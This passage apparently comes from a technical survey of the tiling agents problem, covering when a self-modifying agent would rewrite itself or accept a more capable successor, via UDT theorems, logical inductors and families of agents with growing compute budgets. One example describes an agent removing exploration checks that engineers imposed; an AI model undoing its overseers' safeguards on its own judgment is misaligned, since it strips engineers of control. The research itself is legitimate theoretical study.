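The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will be satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent expects to go on delivering parcels either way, so it might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that deliveries will stop and counts this as a loss. The paper concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

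The theorem about realistic agents shows that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions as good as those the initial policy would have chosen. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a policy that would respond badly to some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the bad response lowers the expected utility of adopting that policy. Keeping the initial policy would be better, so an optimal agent will not adopt the new one. The same argument applies at every later step.

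The earlier theorem in *Model-based Utility Functions* assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, whereas this one allows the agent to break ties in any way. It covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy could prescribe very bad actions in situations that never arise.

Under this theorem, the initial policy is already the best possible by the agent's own beliefs, so a more capable successor is impossible and later policies can only equal the first. The paper treats perfect rationality as a limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. An agent that has not reached this limit does not meet the theorem's assumption and may have good reason to change itself. The paper mentions that changes that only save computing time may be useful, but its model counts them as neither gains nor losses.

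A change that the agent believes is harmless may also do harm if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose engineers make the delivery agent take the south road one day in ten, in case conditions there have changed. The agent expects to deliver 8 parcels a day by the north road and 7 by the south, so it thinks these checks lose an average of 0.1 parcels a day. If it doesn't expect to learn anything that would make up for that loss, it will remove the checks, and it will never find out if it could now deliver 9 parcels by the south road. The paper warns that realistic agents may turn themselves into agents that do not explore in this way.

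### Copying a rival's next move

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 post, sets out to show that a maximiser will always choose a maximiser of the same design as its successor, provided that it breaks ties in favour of that design. The post does not assume that the agent starts with an optimal policy. On each turn, a program chooses an action and the program that will act next. A maximiser chooses the pair with the highest expected utility by its current probabilities, which may improve from turn to turn.

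The proof needs four assumptions:

- **Abstract and concrete values agree.** If the agent is going to take action 4, it must expect the same utility from "I take whatever action I choose" as from "I take action 4".
- **The environment is fair.** An action must be worth the same whichever program takes it.
- **The maximiser can copy its rivals.** Before it acts, it must be able to compute what any rival program would do in its place.
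- **The agent trusts its later estimates.** Given some fact, the utility it expects now must equal its present expectation of what it will estimate later.

A game against a perfect predictor shows how the first assumption can fail. The agent and the predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins a point if their choices differ. An agent that treats the prediction as fixed may expect 0.5 points from heads and 0.5 from tails. But it knows that it always loses, so it expects 0 from "whatever I choose". An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the prediction expects 0 in all three cases, which satisfies the assumption.

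The post acknowledges that the assumption about later estimates is false in general. Suppose the delivery agent knows it will get no road report tomorrow. If it assumes the north road is closed, it expects no parcels from going north. But even if the road is closed, the agent will not know that tomorrow, so it will still estimate 8. The assumption is more plausible for facts the later agent is certain to know, such as its action on the previous turn.

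For the proof, let M be a maximiser of the agent's own design. Suppose the agent expects more from handing over to some other program, B, than from handing over to M.

1. On the next turn, M could compute which action and successor B would choose, and choose them itself. Because the environment is fair, they would be worth the same.
2. M chooses the option with the highest expected utility by its own estimates at that time. So it values its own choice at least as highly as B's.
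3. "M does whatever it chooses" is worth as much as the particular option that M chooses. The present agent can therefore use step 2 without knowing which option that is.
4. The present agent trusts M's estimates, so it expects at least as much from M as from B. This contradicts the supposition.

The post explains the need for copying with an environment that rewards an agent for correctly performing the hamster dance. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the next step is to raise its left arm, and has access to a program that knows the whole dance. If a correct step is worth 1, raising the left arm is worth 0.8 and letting the program make its move is worth 1. An agent that can run the program and see its next move can make that move itself, so it has no need to hand over control. Without that ability, it has an incentive to hand over control even though the environment is fair.

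A more capable successor offers exactly this incentive. Suppose the successor's planner takes a minute on a machine a hundred times faster than the delivery agent's. The agent would need 100 minutes to compute the same choice, by which time the vans should have left. The theorem applies to B only if M can compute B's choices in time to make them itself, and in that case B adds nothing.

The proof allows some improvement over time. Only the next turn's M has to compute B's move, so the present agent can trust M without predicting that move, in line with the Vingean principle. M may also have better probabilities by then, especially if they come from a logical inductor. But this improvement is part of M's design, and the agent would get it without changing itself.

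In the comments, the post's author explains that the search covers only a limited set of programs guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time, though later agents can add more. A commenter points out that every program in such a set might be far from optimal. In another exchange, a commenter thinks the fairness assumption is unnecessary because the post already defines utility by the sequence of actions. The author replies that the environment might contain a fixed prediction of what the maximiser will do and punish that action. The same sequence of actions would then always earn the same score, but learning that the maximiser had chosen an action would still be evidence that the action scores badly.

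The commenter also objects that a logical inductor does not become certain of every true statement, even in the limit. The author answers that the proof needs certainty only about facts the agent will have settled by the next turn. However, the author later became less confident about trust in later estimates.

Exploration causes a further difficulty. If M sometimes tries an action it does not think best, step 2 fails, because M might choose something worse than B's option. But an agent that never explores has little basis for estimating what would happen if it took an action it always avoids. It might believe that it would take the north road only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect going north to end in disaster, so it would never go north and find out otherwise.

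The author considers the proof unsatisfactory mainly because it relies on exact equalities that a logical inductor reaches only in the limit. Because the proof covers only one turn ahead, the author hopes that small errors will not build up along a line of successors. The author is also unsure how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a task to the next.

### Choosing as if in advance

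Demski and colleagues use a different decision rule, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It calculates expected utility from its prior, without updating on its observations.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45.

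Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $10 and refuses to pay. Before the flip, it would have wanted to rewrite itself into an agent that pays, so its design does not tile. An updateless agent pays without any rewrite. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* gives the general argument that UDT already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it has no need to modify itself.

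UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, covering every situation. In Theorem 1, Demski and colleagues show that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification under Policy Fairness, the assumption that only behaviour affects utility. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it and therefore has the same expected utility.

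Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. The agent settles every choice in advance with a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Under the Vingean principle, an agent cannot plan this way for a successor that makes better decisions than it does.

UDT 1.0 chooses only the action for the situation it is in and may be uncertain how it will choose in others, which can lead to coordination failures. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent must press a red or green button twice. It forgets the first press, but someone tells it which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If at each press it is 90% sure that the other will be red, it values red at 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and green at 0.1 × $10 = $1. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10.

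Such an agent would gain by turning itself into one that presses green. Theorem 2 excludes this case by assuming Policy Coordination, which says that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good when considered alone. The proof compares the agent's policy with a version that behaves identically but does not self-modify. The two are equally good under Policy Fairness, so by Policy Coordination the action without self-modification is at least as good in every situation. UDT 1.0 therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

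Demski and colleagues object to their own assumption here because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. The agent does not reason about how it will make those decisions.

### Trusting a later choice

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 by having the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Suppose the delivery agent can rewrite its code today so that it will take the south road tomorrow if it rains. The theorem makes five assumptions:

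- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each rewrite fixes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and cannot force a further rewrite.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Rewriting the code to force the south road is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it and then taking the south road anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that tomorrow it will take the action with the highest expected utility, although it may not know which action that is.
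- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the action that looks best tomorrow, considered alone, also belongs to the best combination of actions for today and tomorrow.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. The agent must expect at least as much from "tomorrow I will take whichever action belongs to the best combination" as from the best particular combination.

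The proof shows that forcing the south road is worth no more to the agent than the best action that leaves its code alone:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as a particular combination, which is to pretend to rewrite the code today and take the south road tomorrow.
2. This combination is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and any particular action tomorrow.
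3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is worth no more than the best ordinary action today followed by "whichever action belongs to the best combination".
4. By Action Coordination, "whichever action belongs to the best combination" is the same as "whichever action looks best tomorrow".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it will take this action anyway. So the value in step 3 is simply the value of the best ordinary action today.

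Demski and colleagues say that Faith in Joint Argmax is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent has to value its later action as accurately as if it knew what that action would be, although it does not have to know. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Suppose that on a rainy day the south road is worth 7 parcels and the north road 5. The agent has not finished the calculation, so it assigns a 10% chance to choosing the north road, and it would not take that choice as evidence that the north road was better. It then values tomorrow's choice at 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8. Rewriting itself to force the south road is worth 7, so the agent prefers to do that. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value tomorrow's choice at 7 or more.

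The assumption is even stronger than it appears for an agent whose probabilities obey the usual laws. An average of 7 and 5 equals 7 only if the 5 has no weight, so an agent that is certain of how it will decide can value tomorrow's choice at 7 only if it is also certain that it will choose the south road. In general, the agent must already know its later action unless several actions tie for best. Demski and colleagues also allow the agent to overestimate the value of its later choice, but only an agent with inconsistent probabilities could do so here.

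Deep Blue's programmers trusted their program without having to value its next move as highly as the best move on the board.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to paradoxes of self-reference. Demski and colleagues suggest working within a system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid such contradictions, though no one could feasibly run it on a computer. They describe all their theorems as mathematical sketches.

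A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises a separate difficulty with Fine-Grained Fairness. An updateless agent's decision tomorrow may be correlated with facts that are uncorrelated with its decision today. Suppose another company uses the same planning program and will choose its roads tomorrow. The delivery agent's choice tomorrow is then evidence of what the other company will do, but rewriting itself today is not evidence if the other company has no chance to do the same. The agent may therefore value forcing a road through a rewrite today differently from choosing that road tomorrow, and may not want to leave the decision to its later self. One reply in the same discussion is that tiling arguments always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is when a design tiles.

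### Changes that one rewrite cannot make

Limited Self-Modification excludes most of the changes that would make a successor more capable. Suppose an agent faces 20 possible situations with two actions in each. Of the 1,048,575 other policies it could adopt, only 20 differ from its own in exactly one choice. A better planner or more accurate beliefs would normally change many choices at once.

An agent can see no benefit in changing one or two of its actions even when changing more at once would benefit it. Suppose the button game has three presses, and pays $10 for all green, $5 for all red and nothing otherwise. The agent is certain that it will press red each time, and when it considers changing one or two presses, it assumes that the others will stay red. Changing one or two presses to green would then reduce its payment from $5 to nothing. Red is therefore the best choice for each press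 alone and for each pair of presses, so all the assumptions of Theorem 3 hold. The agent has no reason to make any rewrite that the theorem allows, even though a successor that pressed green three times would get $10.

Demski and colleagues think this limit could be relaxed considerably, but they expect some limits to remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it has only ever seen some of the consequences. They also assume in their model that a self-modification always works as intended, so the theorem does not cover modifications that fail.

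Relaxing the limit would not by itself make the theorem an argument for accepting better successors. Under the theorem, every change it covers is worth no more to the agent than the best ordinary action. By the agent's own standard, a more capable successor is worth more, so the theorem can apply only where no such successor is available. Extending it to cover rewrites of three presses at once would require another assumption to rule out the button game, because the agent should change itself in that game.

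An agent that does not strictly prefer to change may still be indifferent between staying as it is and accepting an equally good successor. Indifference allows it to change but gives it no way to tell which successors are better. To accept an improvement for a reason, the agent must be able to value at least one successor above itself and have grounds for believing that valuation.

Updateless agents have another problem with improving their beliefs. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent with limited computing power may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, because it has not had time to think. If it keeps judging every action by those early beliefs, it wastes much of what it works out later.

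They illustrate a possible solution with a second version of counterfactual mugging, in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice flips. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and pay, as it would for a fair coin.

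An updateless agent with a suitable prior therefore uses evidence when doing so helps it. Demski and colleagues want a limited agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, but they do not yet know how to achieve this.

### Being right on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax so that an agent with limited computing power could satisfy it. The note is undated but cites a manuscript from September 2025. It appears on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who gives no surname, and nothing there suggests that anyone has reviewed its theorems.

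The note first shows that an error in Faith in Joint Argmax carries over to the conclusion of Theorem 3 without growing. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. In the rainy-day example, the agent valued its later choice at 6.8 instead of 7, so forcing the south road looked better by 0.2. If Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also hold only approximately, their errors add to the total.

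The agent in the note then repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and learns from the results. It uses a model of learning that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023, in which each hypothesis consists of a recommended action and a promised reward. The agent compares the promised rewards with the rewards it gets. Under the note's conditions, the average amount by which its choices fall short of the best approaches zero, and so does the average amount by which rewriting itself looks better than carrying on.

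An average can approach zero even if errors never stop. Suppose the agent makes an error of 1 parcel only on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Its average error is 0.1 parcels over the first 100 rounds, 0.01 over the first 10,000 and 0.001 over the first million. These errors hardly matter when the agent chooses a road every day, but they matter much more if it can permanently hand over to a successor, because a bad handover affects every round that follows. The note proves that if the best combination of actions leads by a fixed margin, the share of rounds in which the agent chooses it approaches 100%, but this does not guarantee the right choice on any particular round.

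The note's main result also requires that what the agent does in one situation is not evidence about what it does in another. An example from the note, restated in parcels, shows what can happen otherwise. The north road delivers 9 parcels if the agent makes the good choice in some other situation and 2 if it makes the bad one, while the south road delivers 8 or 1. The north road is better by one parcel in either case. But if choosing north is evidence that the agent makes the bad choice elsewhere, and choosing south is evidence that it makes the good one, the agent expects 2 parcels from the north road and 8 from the south road, so it goes south.

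The note gives two ways to do without this condition. The first uses a weaker condition that the agent can check for itself, but this may restrict the agent to arrangements that do not include the best one overall. In the second, the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but it explores in a shrinking share of rounds, so the average loss from exploring approaches zero. It need not test any irreversible rewrite, because Fine-Grained Fairness makes a rewrite worth the same as a combination of ordinary actions that it can try instead. This method assumes that the average reward for each combination does not change over time, and it does not work for an agent that makes only one decision.

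Exploration broke the proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. The note avoids this problem by requiring the agent to be right only on average, but it does not show that the agent would keep its commitment. A realistic agent may want to remove its own exploration, which would change infinitely many later choices. The note's theorems do not cover that rewrite because they still allow each rewrite to change only one choice.

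The note also requires the successor to use the same logical inductor as the original, so the two share the same probabilities. It leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, in which case the original would have to compare two sets of estimates. A more capable successor would often have its own inductor, since better beliefs might be one of its advantages.

Work on this question has begun. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) describes following up Scott Garrabrant's idea of improving the tiling theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. According to Demski's profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, he has also turned to agents that update on what they learn, and asks when one inductor should trust another.

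## Accepting later members of a family that approaches expected-utility maximisation

An agent has better grounds for trusting another agent's estimates if it knows how the two are related. Suppose every candidate successor has the original's design and utility function, and differs only in how much it can compute before acting. The original can then rely on facts about the whole series without predicting what any one agent will choose.

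### Defining the family

The family consists of agents A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on, where n is the budget of A(n), the amount of computing it can do for each decision. Unlike κ in model polymorphism, n measures real resources. The budget limits which actions the agent can examine and how far it can refine its probabilities. S(n) is the set of actions that A(n) can examine, and E(n)[u | a] is the expected utility of action a by the beliefs A(n) reaches within its budget.

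A(n) takes the action a in S(n) with the highest E(n)[u | a].

The utility function u is the same for every n. Comparing the agents also requires an outside measure of value, such as the true frequencies of the problems they will face. By that measure, let V* be the highest expected utility that any available action offers, and let V(n) be what A(n) achieves. The loss is the difference:

L(n) = V* − V(n)

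The family approaches expected-utility maximisation if L(n) tends to 0. This means that for any positive number, the loss stays below that number from some point in the series onwards.

The four options in the earlier example are worth 2, 5, 7 and 10. If A(n) examines the first n of them and values them correctly, then A(2) takes the option worth 5 and has a loss of 5. A(3) has a loss of 3, and A(4) has none.

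Real agents also make errors in valuing the options they examine. Let s(n) be the gap between the best option of all and the best one A(n) examines, and let e(n) be the largest error in its estimates of the options it examines. If the best examined option is really worth 10, its estimate is at least 10 − e(n). The agent takes the option with the highest estimate, so that option's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is at least 10 − 2e(n). Therefore:

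L(n) ≤ s(n) + 2e(n)

The loss tends to 0 if both terms do. The first can shrink quickly even when there are far too many options to examine. An agent that measures 500 delivery routes chosen at random has a 99.3% chance of measuring at least one from the best 1%, however many routes there are. The second term is harder to control, because every extra option measured is another chance of a large error. This is the optimiser's curse again, so a bigger search does not reduce the loss unless the estimates also improve.

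### Why a better member always exists

If L(n) tends to 0 and A(n) has a loss above 0, some later member has a smaller loss. By the definition of a limit, with A(n)'s loss as the small positive number, every member's loss is below A(n)'s from some point onwards. We can therefore choose any member beyond both that point and n.

All but finitely many later members are better than A(n). If none of them has a loss of exactly 0, the same argument applies to each successor, so there can be an endless line of successors, each strictly better than the one before.

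The proof does not mention any particular action, so it satisfies the Vingean principle. It also avoids the restriction in the same-choice rule, because A(2) and A(4) in the four-option example choose different options. Slepnev's step rule in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* also compares agents by a number attached to each, but that number measures only safety, in terms of how soon a program could lose, while the number here measures how much utility the agent achieves.

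### Later members can be worse

The result shows that a better successor exists, but it does not identify one. Suppose the losses of A(1) to A(4) are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A(3) has a larger budget than A(2) but also a higher loss, so A(2) should skip it and move to A(4).

Losses can rise in this way because agents can misjudge the value of their options. If every agent valued its options correctly and could examine everything its predecessor could, the loss would never rise. But if A(4) in the four-option example mistakenly values the worst option at 11, it takes that option and gets 2, whereas A(2) would have got 5.

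Knowing only that L(n) tends to 0 doesn't help A(2) choose, because that limit is consistent with any losses for the next million members. It needs a bound that applies to a particular successor.

Suppose it knows that L(m) ≤ 1/m for every m, and that its own loss is 0.2. A(5) is guaranteed a loss of at most 0.2, which might be no improvement. A(6) has a loss of at most 1/6, or about 0.167, so it is certainly better. How large the successor must be depends heavily on the bound:

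| Known bound on L(m) | First m with a loss certainly below 0.2 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/m | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 1/√m | 26 | 101 | 401 |
| 1/log₂ m | 33 | 1,025 | 1,048,577 |

With the slowest of these bounds, cutting an agent's guaranteed loss from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about a thousand times the budget. The family still approaches perfect maximisation, but it may never be possible to build the members that get close.

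To be sure of an improvement, the agent also needs a lower bound on its own loss that exceeds the upper bound on its successor's. If A(5) knows only that its own loss is at most 0.2, its true loss might be 0.05, and A(6) might do worse with a loss of 0.16. The agent might get a lower bound by reviewing its work. The delivery agent could spend the night measuring more routes for the addresses it visited that day. If the best of these routes would have been better by 0.2 on average, and the agent could have chosen them with the information it had, its loss is at least 0.2 on days like those.

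### When to stop handing over

If each agent always prefers a better successor, the agents may keep replacing themselves and never do anything else. Suppose there is a single task, and A(n) would earn 1 − L(n) by doing it. If every member has some loss, each can hand over to a better one, so none ever does the task. This resembles the procrastination paradox, although here each agent is right that some later agent would do the task better.

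The problem disappears if delay makes the task less valuable. Suppose each agent can build a successor with half its own loss, and each handover reduces the value of the finished task by 1%. An agent with a loss of 0.025 would earn 0.975 by acting now. Its successor would earn 0.9875, reduced by 1% to about 0.978, so the agent hands over. The successor can then earn 0.9875 by acting, but only 0.99375 × 0.99, or about 0.984, by handing over again, so it does the task. A line of agents that starts with a loss of 0.2 therefore makes four handovers before doing the task.

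More generally, the total gain from any line of successors is at most the original agent's loss. If that loss is 0.01, a handover that would itself lower expected utility by more than 0.01 is not worth making.

### Errors that build up

A mistake about which member is better does not make later agents worse, because L(m) depends only on m. If A(2) wrongly hands over to A(3), A(3) can still move to A(4), and A(4) is as good as if the mistake had never happened.

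Damage to the design carries over to later agents. Suppose a handover slightly corrupts the utility function and every later agent copies the corrupted version. If the kth handover adds a permanent loss of up to δ(k), the total loss after K handovers could be as high as L(m) + δ(1) + δ(2) + ... + δ(K), where m is the present agent's budget. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* similarly finds that errors in valuing a later choice add to the final result.

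Whether the total stays small depends on how quickly the damage shrinks from one handover to the next. On a scale where the best achievable utility is 1:

| Damage at the kth handover | Total after 100 handovers | Total after 1,000,000 | Long-run total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k² | 0.0163 | 0.0164 | Always below 0.0165 |
| 0.01/k | 0.052 | 0.144 | Grows without limit |

The damage shrinks towards 0 in both cases, but the sum of 1/k² is finite and the sum of 1/k is not.

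The same distinction applies to the risk of ruin. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a commenter pointed out that the chance of failure need not be almost zero at every step. Chances of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2%. For the chocolate game, a commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* similarly suggested accepting a chance ε(n) of failure at the nth generation, provided that the product of all the terms 1 − ε(n) stays close to 1. If ε(n) is 0.01/n², the line survives forever with a probability of about 98%. If it is 0.01/n, the chance of survival is about 87% after a million generations, but it tends to 0 as the number of generations grows.

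Someone replying to the first suggestion asked why independent risks would fall at all. They could fall because later agents have larger budgets for checking their successors. Suppose each check misses a fatal fault one time in ten, and each agent can run one more check than its predecessor. If every successor started with a fatal fault, two checks would miss it with probability 0.01, three with probability 0.001, and so on. These figures hold only if the checks are independent. If they all rely on the same false assumption about the successor's hardware, a fault that passes one check may pass them all.

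The commenter Jacob proposed limiting the total risk with a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present one, so that any step towards failure is balanced by a chance of moving away from it. Another commenter, Benja, illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and dies out for good if its share reaches 0. If it starts with a share of 0.8 and follows a strategy under which its expected share never falls, its expected share is at least 0.8 after any number of steps. Since its share can't exceed 1, it must have at least an 80% chance of having survived. For an AI, some measure of its quality would replace the share of resources.

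Benja thought this mostly restated the problem, since it left open how to keep the expectation from falling. Jacob replied that the restatement was useful because it suggested approaches, such as taking a risk only when the agent expects to learn something that will reduce later risks.

Achieved utility can serve as the measure of quality in the family. Suppose the best achievable utility is 1, ruin is worth 0, and each agent accepts a successor only if the successor's expected utility is at least as high as its own. A member with a loss of 0.2, and so a utility of 0.8, then starts a line of successors with at most a 20% chance of ever being ruined. If its loss is 0.01, the chance is at most 1%, because less remains to be gained. An agent that already achieves 0.99 would be wrong to accept a 2% chance of ruin even for a perfect successor, since its expected utility would fall to 0.98.

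This guarantee depends on accurate estimates of the risks. A commenter trying to extend proofs about successors to cover approximate beliefs asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from, and doubted that testing could provide them when conditions change.

### What the original has to believe

The loss is measured from outside A(n), but A(n) must decide using its own beliefs. To accept A(m), it therefore has to expect more utility from A(m) than from itself.

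Suppose the delivery agent has two routes. The first delivers 8 parcels. The second delivers 10 or 4, depending on the result of a calculation that A(n) can't finish in time. A(n) thinks the two results are equally likely, so it values the second route at 7 and takes the first. A(m) could finish the calculation and take the better route. A(n) therefore expects A(m) to deliver 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 parcels, which gives it a reason to hand over even though it doesn't know which route A(m) will take.

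The original can approve a successor that sometimes makes mistakes. If A(n) thinks A(m) will get the calculation wrong one time in ten, it expects 8.7 parcels. With an error rate of e, it expects 9 − 3e parcels, so handing over is worthwhile as long as e is below one third. A successor that knew it was wrong more often than that would ignore its calculation and take the first route, so the danger is a successor that underestimates its error rate.

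More generally, A(n) can trust A(m) if A(m) examines every action A(n) would examine and, as in the earlier condition for trusting a later maximiser, A(n) would adopt all of A(m)'s estimates if it saw them together. Handing over then looks at least as good to A(n) as acting itself, provided the handover itself loses no utility and works as intended. It looks strictly better if A(n) thinks the extra computing might reveal an improvement.

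A(n) can confirm by reading A(m)'s code that A(m) has the same utility function, uses the same rule for choosing and has a larger budget. It also needs to know that A(m)'s beliefs about the roads will be accurate, and it can't learn that from the code alone.

*Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017) argues that ordinary utility maximisation is the wrong way to judge a successor. An agent can work out the results of a simple action such as eating chocolate, but it can't fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself. On this view, accepting a successor is like cooperating with another player, and one theory should cover both.

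In the route example, however, A(n) needs only an estimate of how often A(m) errs, not a full understanding of it. Commenters on the post also point out that an agent that builds its successor knows what goals and code it put in, whereas a stranger can lie about its goals and supply false source code. One adds that the agent would still be uncertain about what the code implies. The comparison with cooperation is most convincing for a successor with an unfamiliar design, but within a family, A(n) already has long experience running the same design with a smaller budget.

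### Beliefs that improve with time

A logical inductor is a concrete example of a system whose beliefs improve with more computing. It works like a market in mathematical claims. Each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the inductor's probability for the claim. The traders are simple programs with limited time to make each day's trades. The inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

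Consider the claims that the 10th digit of pi is a 7, that the 100th is, that the 1,000th is, and so on. Suppose one in ten of these claims is true and no simple program can tell which. If the price of every share stayed at 50 cents, a trader could keep selling them, gaining 50 cents nine times out of ten and losing 50 cents otherwise, for an average profit of 40 cents per share. To prevent unlimited profits, the inductor has to move the price towards 10 cents. The inductor eventually gives sensible probabilities for digits it has had no time to calculate.

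If E(n) stands for an inductor's expectations after n days, A(n) and A(m) can run the same program for different lengths of time. The inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Its expectation for a quantity approaches what it expects its later expectation to be, because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference. As *Working through a small tiling result* explains, if the inductor is told that its later self will give an event probability p, its probability for the event approaches p. This is close to the trust that A(n) needs in A(m).

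These guarantees hold only in the limit. *Working through a small tiling result* warns that an inductor's probabilities may still be "ungrounded", because the theory shows only that the total distortion over infinite time is finite. An agent that must approve a successor on day 1,000 can't tell from the theory whether the distortion is over. The proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* has the same weakness.

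### A tiling result for logical inductors

Another tiling result, credited only to "Sam", covers agents that use logical inductors. The agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, forever. Its utility is a known, computable function of the whole sequence of choices, and the early choices are always enough to determine it approximately. On each turn, the agent uses the inductor to compare 0 with 1, assuming that it will make the later choices itself.

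Suppose the agent considers letting another program, B, make its next few choices. B must be simple enough for the inductor to compute B's choices in advance. The theorem shows that, for any fixed number of turns, the expected gain from using B either tends to 0 or becomes negative. Later choices have less and less effect on total utility, so without rescaling, any gain would shrink anyway and the result would be trivial. The theorem therefore uses a utility rescaled on each turn so that the present choice still matters.

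The proof assumes that the agent comes to value "whatever I choose" as highly as the particular action it is about to choose, even if its last few actions had been different. With that assumption, each of these steps holds more and more closely as time passes:

1. The agent's present choice is at least as good, by its own estimate, as B's. So letting B choose for one turn is no improvement.
2. Suppose B chooses for one turn and the agent then takes over again. The agent trusts its later estimates, so it values this plan at whatever it expects its later self to estimate.
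3. On the next turn, that later self would value its own choice at least as highly as B's. So letting B choose for two turns is no better than letting it choose for one.
4. The same reasoning covers three turns, four turns and so on, up to the fixed number.

The result gives the family some support, because it shows that an earlier agent comes to trust its later self at least as much as a simple substitute. The later self can be a better reasoner because it has run the inductor for longer. But the theorem doesn't compare the agent with a successor that has a larger budget from the start.

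### Obstacles to a stronger result

The theorem's most serious limit is its condition on B. The agent must work out exactly what B would do in order to compare B's action with its own. It cannot do this if B has similar or greater computing power, or if B's choices depend on probabilities that the inductor doesn't yet have. The condition also excludes a B with modest computing power if it responds to surroundings too complex to simulate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the successors that the Vingean principle is about.

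Lack of experience is another obstacle for any agent that does not explore. If the agent always avoids the south road, its beliefs about that road may stay wrong, and its loss may never tend to 0. Rewriting its own code is an extreme case, since the agent may have no experience of anything similar.

Sam's theorem reduces this problem by giving the agent an explicit formula that maps actions to utility, which it can use to calculate what a different past action would have earned. But this formula can't represent a predictor that responds to the kind of agent it faces. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box containing $1,000. If the agent holds the prediction fixed when it calculates what its other choice would have earned, it will find that taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. It will therefore learn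 to take both, and an accurate predictor will leave the closed box empty.

The usual alternative is to calculate the agent's expected utility conditional on its performing a given sequence of actions. This works badly for long sequences of unusual actions. If the agent gives each of ten actions an independent 1% chance, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. The agent has to divide by this probability to find the expected utility, which magnifies even tiny errors.

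An environment that predicts and punishes the agent's choice, like the opponent in the heads-or-tails game, violates the theorem's main assumption. The agent then has an incentive to change itself if the environment would keep predicting the old version.

The agent's memory also limits trust. Even with two actions, there are over a billion possible histories after 30 turns, so the inductor's traders need a record of past actions to find the claims that concern the agent's actual situation. Suppose the agent records only its last ten actions and assumes that it made its own choices before that. If B takes over for twenty turns, the later agent will have forgotten that B was in charge. Its estimates will then be about a different history, so the argument from later trust holds for only about ten turns.

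Trust over a long period requires many estimates to be accurate at once. Suppose a new condition has to hold on each turn, and the inductor needs 2ᵗ turns to get its estimate for the tth one approximately right. By turn 1,000, it will have done so for only nine conditions. The number of remaining conditions keeps growing, even though the inductor eventually gets each estimate approximately right.

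An agent may therefore refuse a plan that it knows to be good. Suppose a delivery round pays only if the agent completes all 50 stops, and the agent is 98% sure at each stop that it will choose to continue. It gives itself only a 36% chance of finishing, so it may take a less valuable job instead, although it would succeed if it kept going.

### Trust over a limited period

One response is to ask for trust over a limited period instead of forever. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a design for self-improving programs with a similar limit. The program simulates its own code for at most T steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version. That version can do the same, which gives a sequence of programs S₀, S₁, S₂, …

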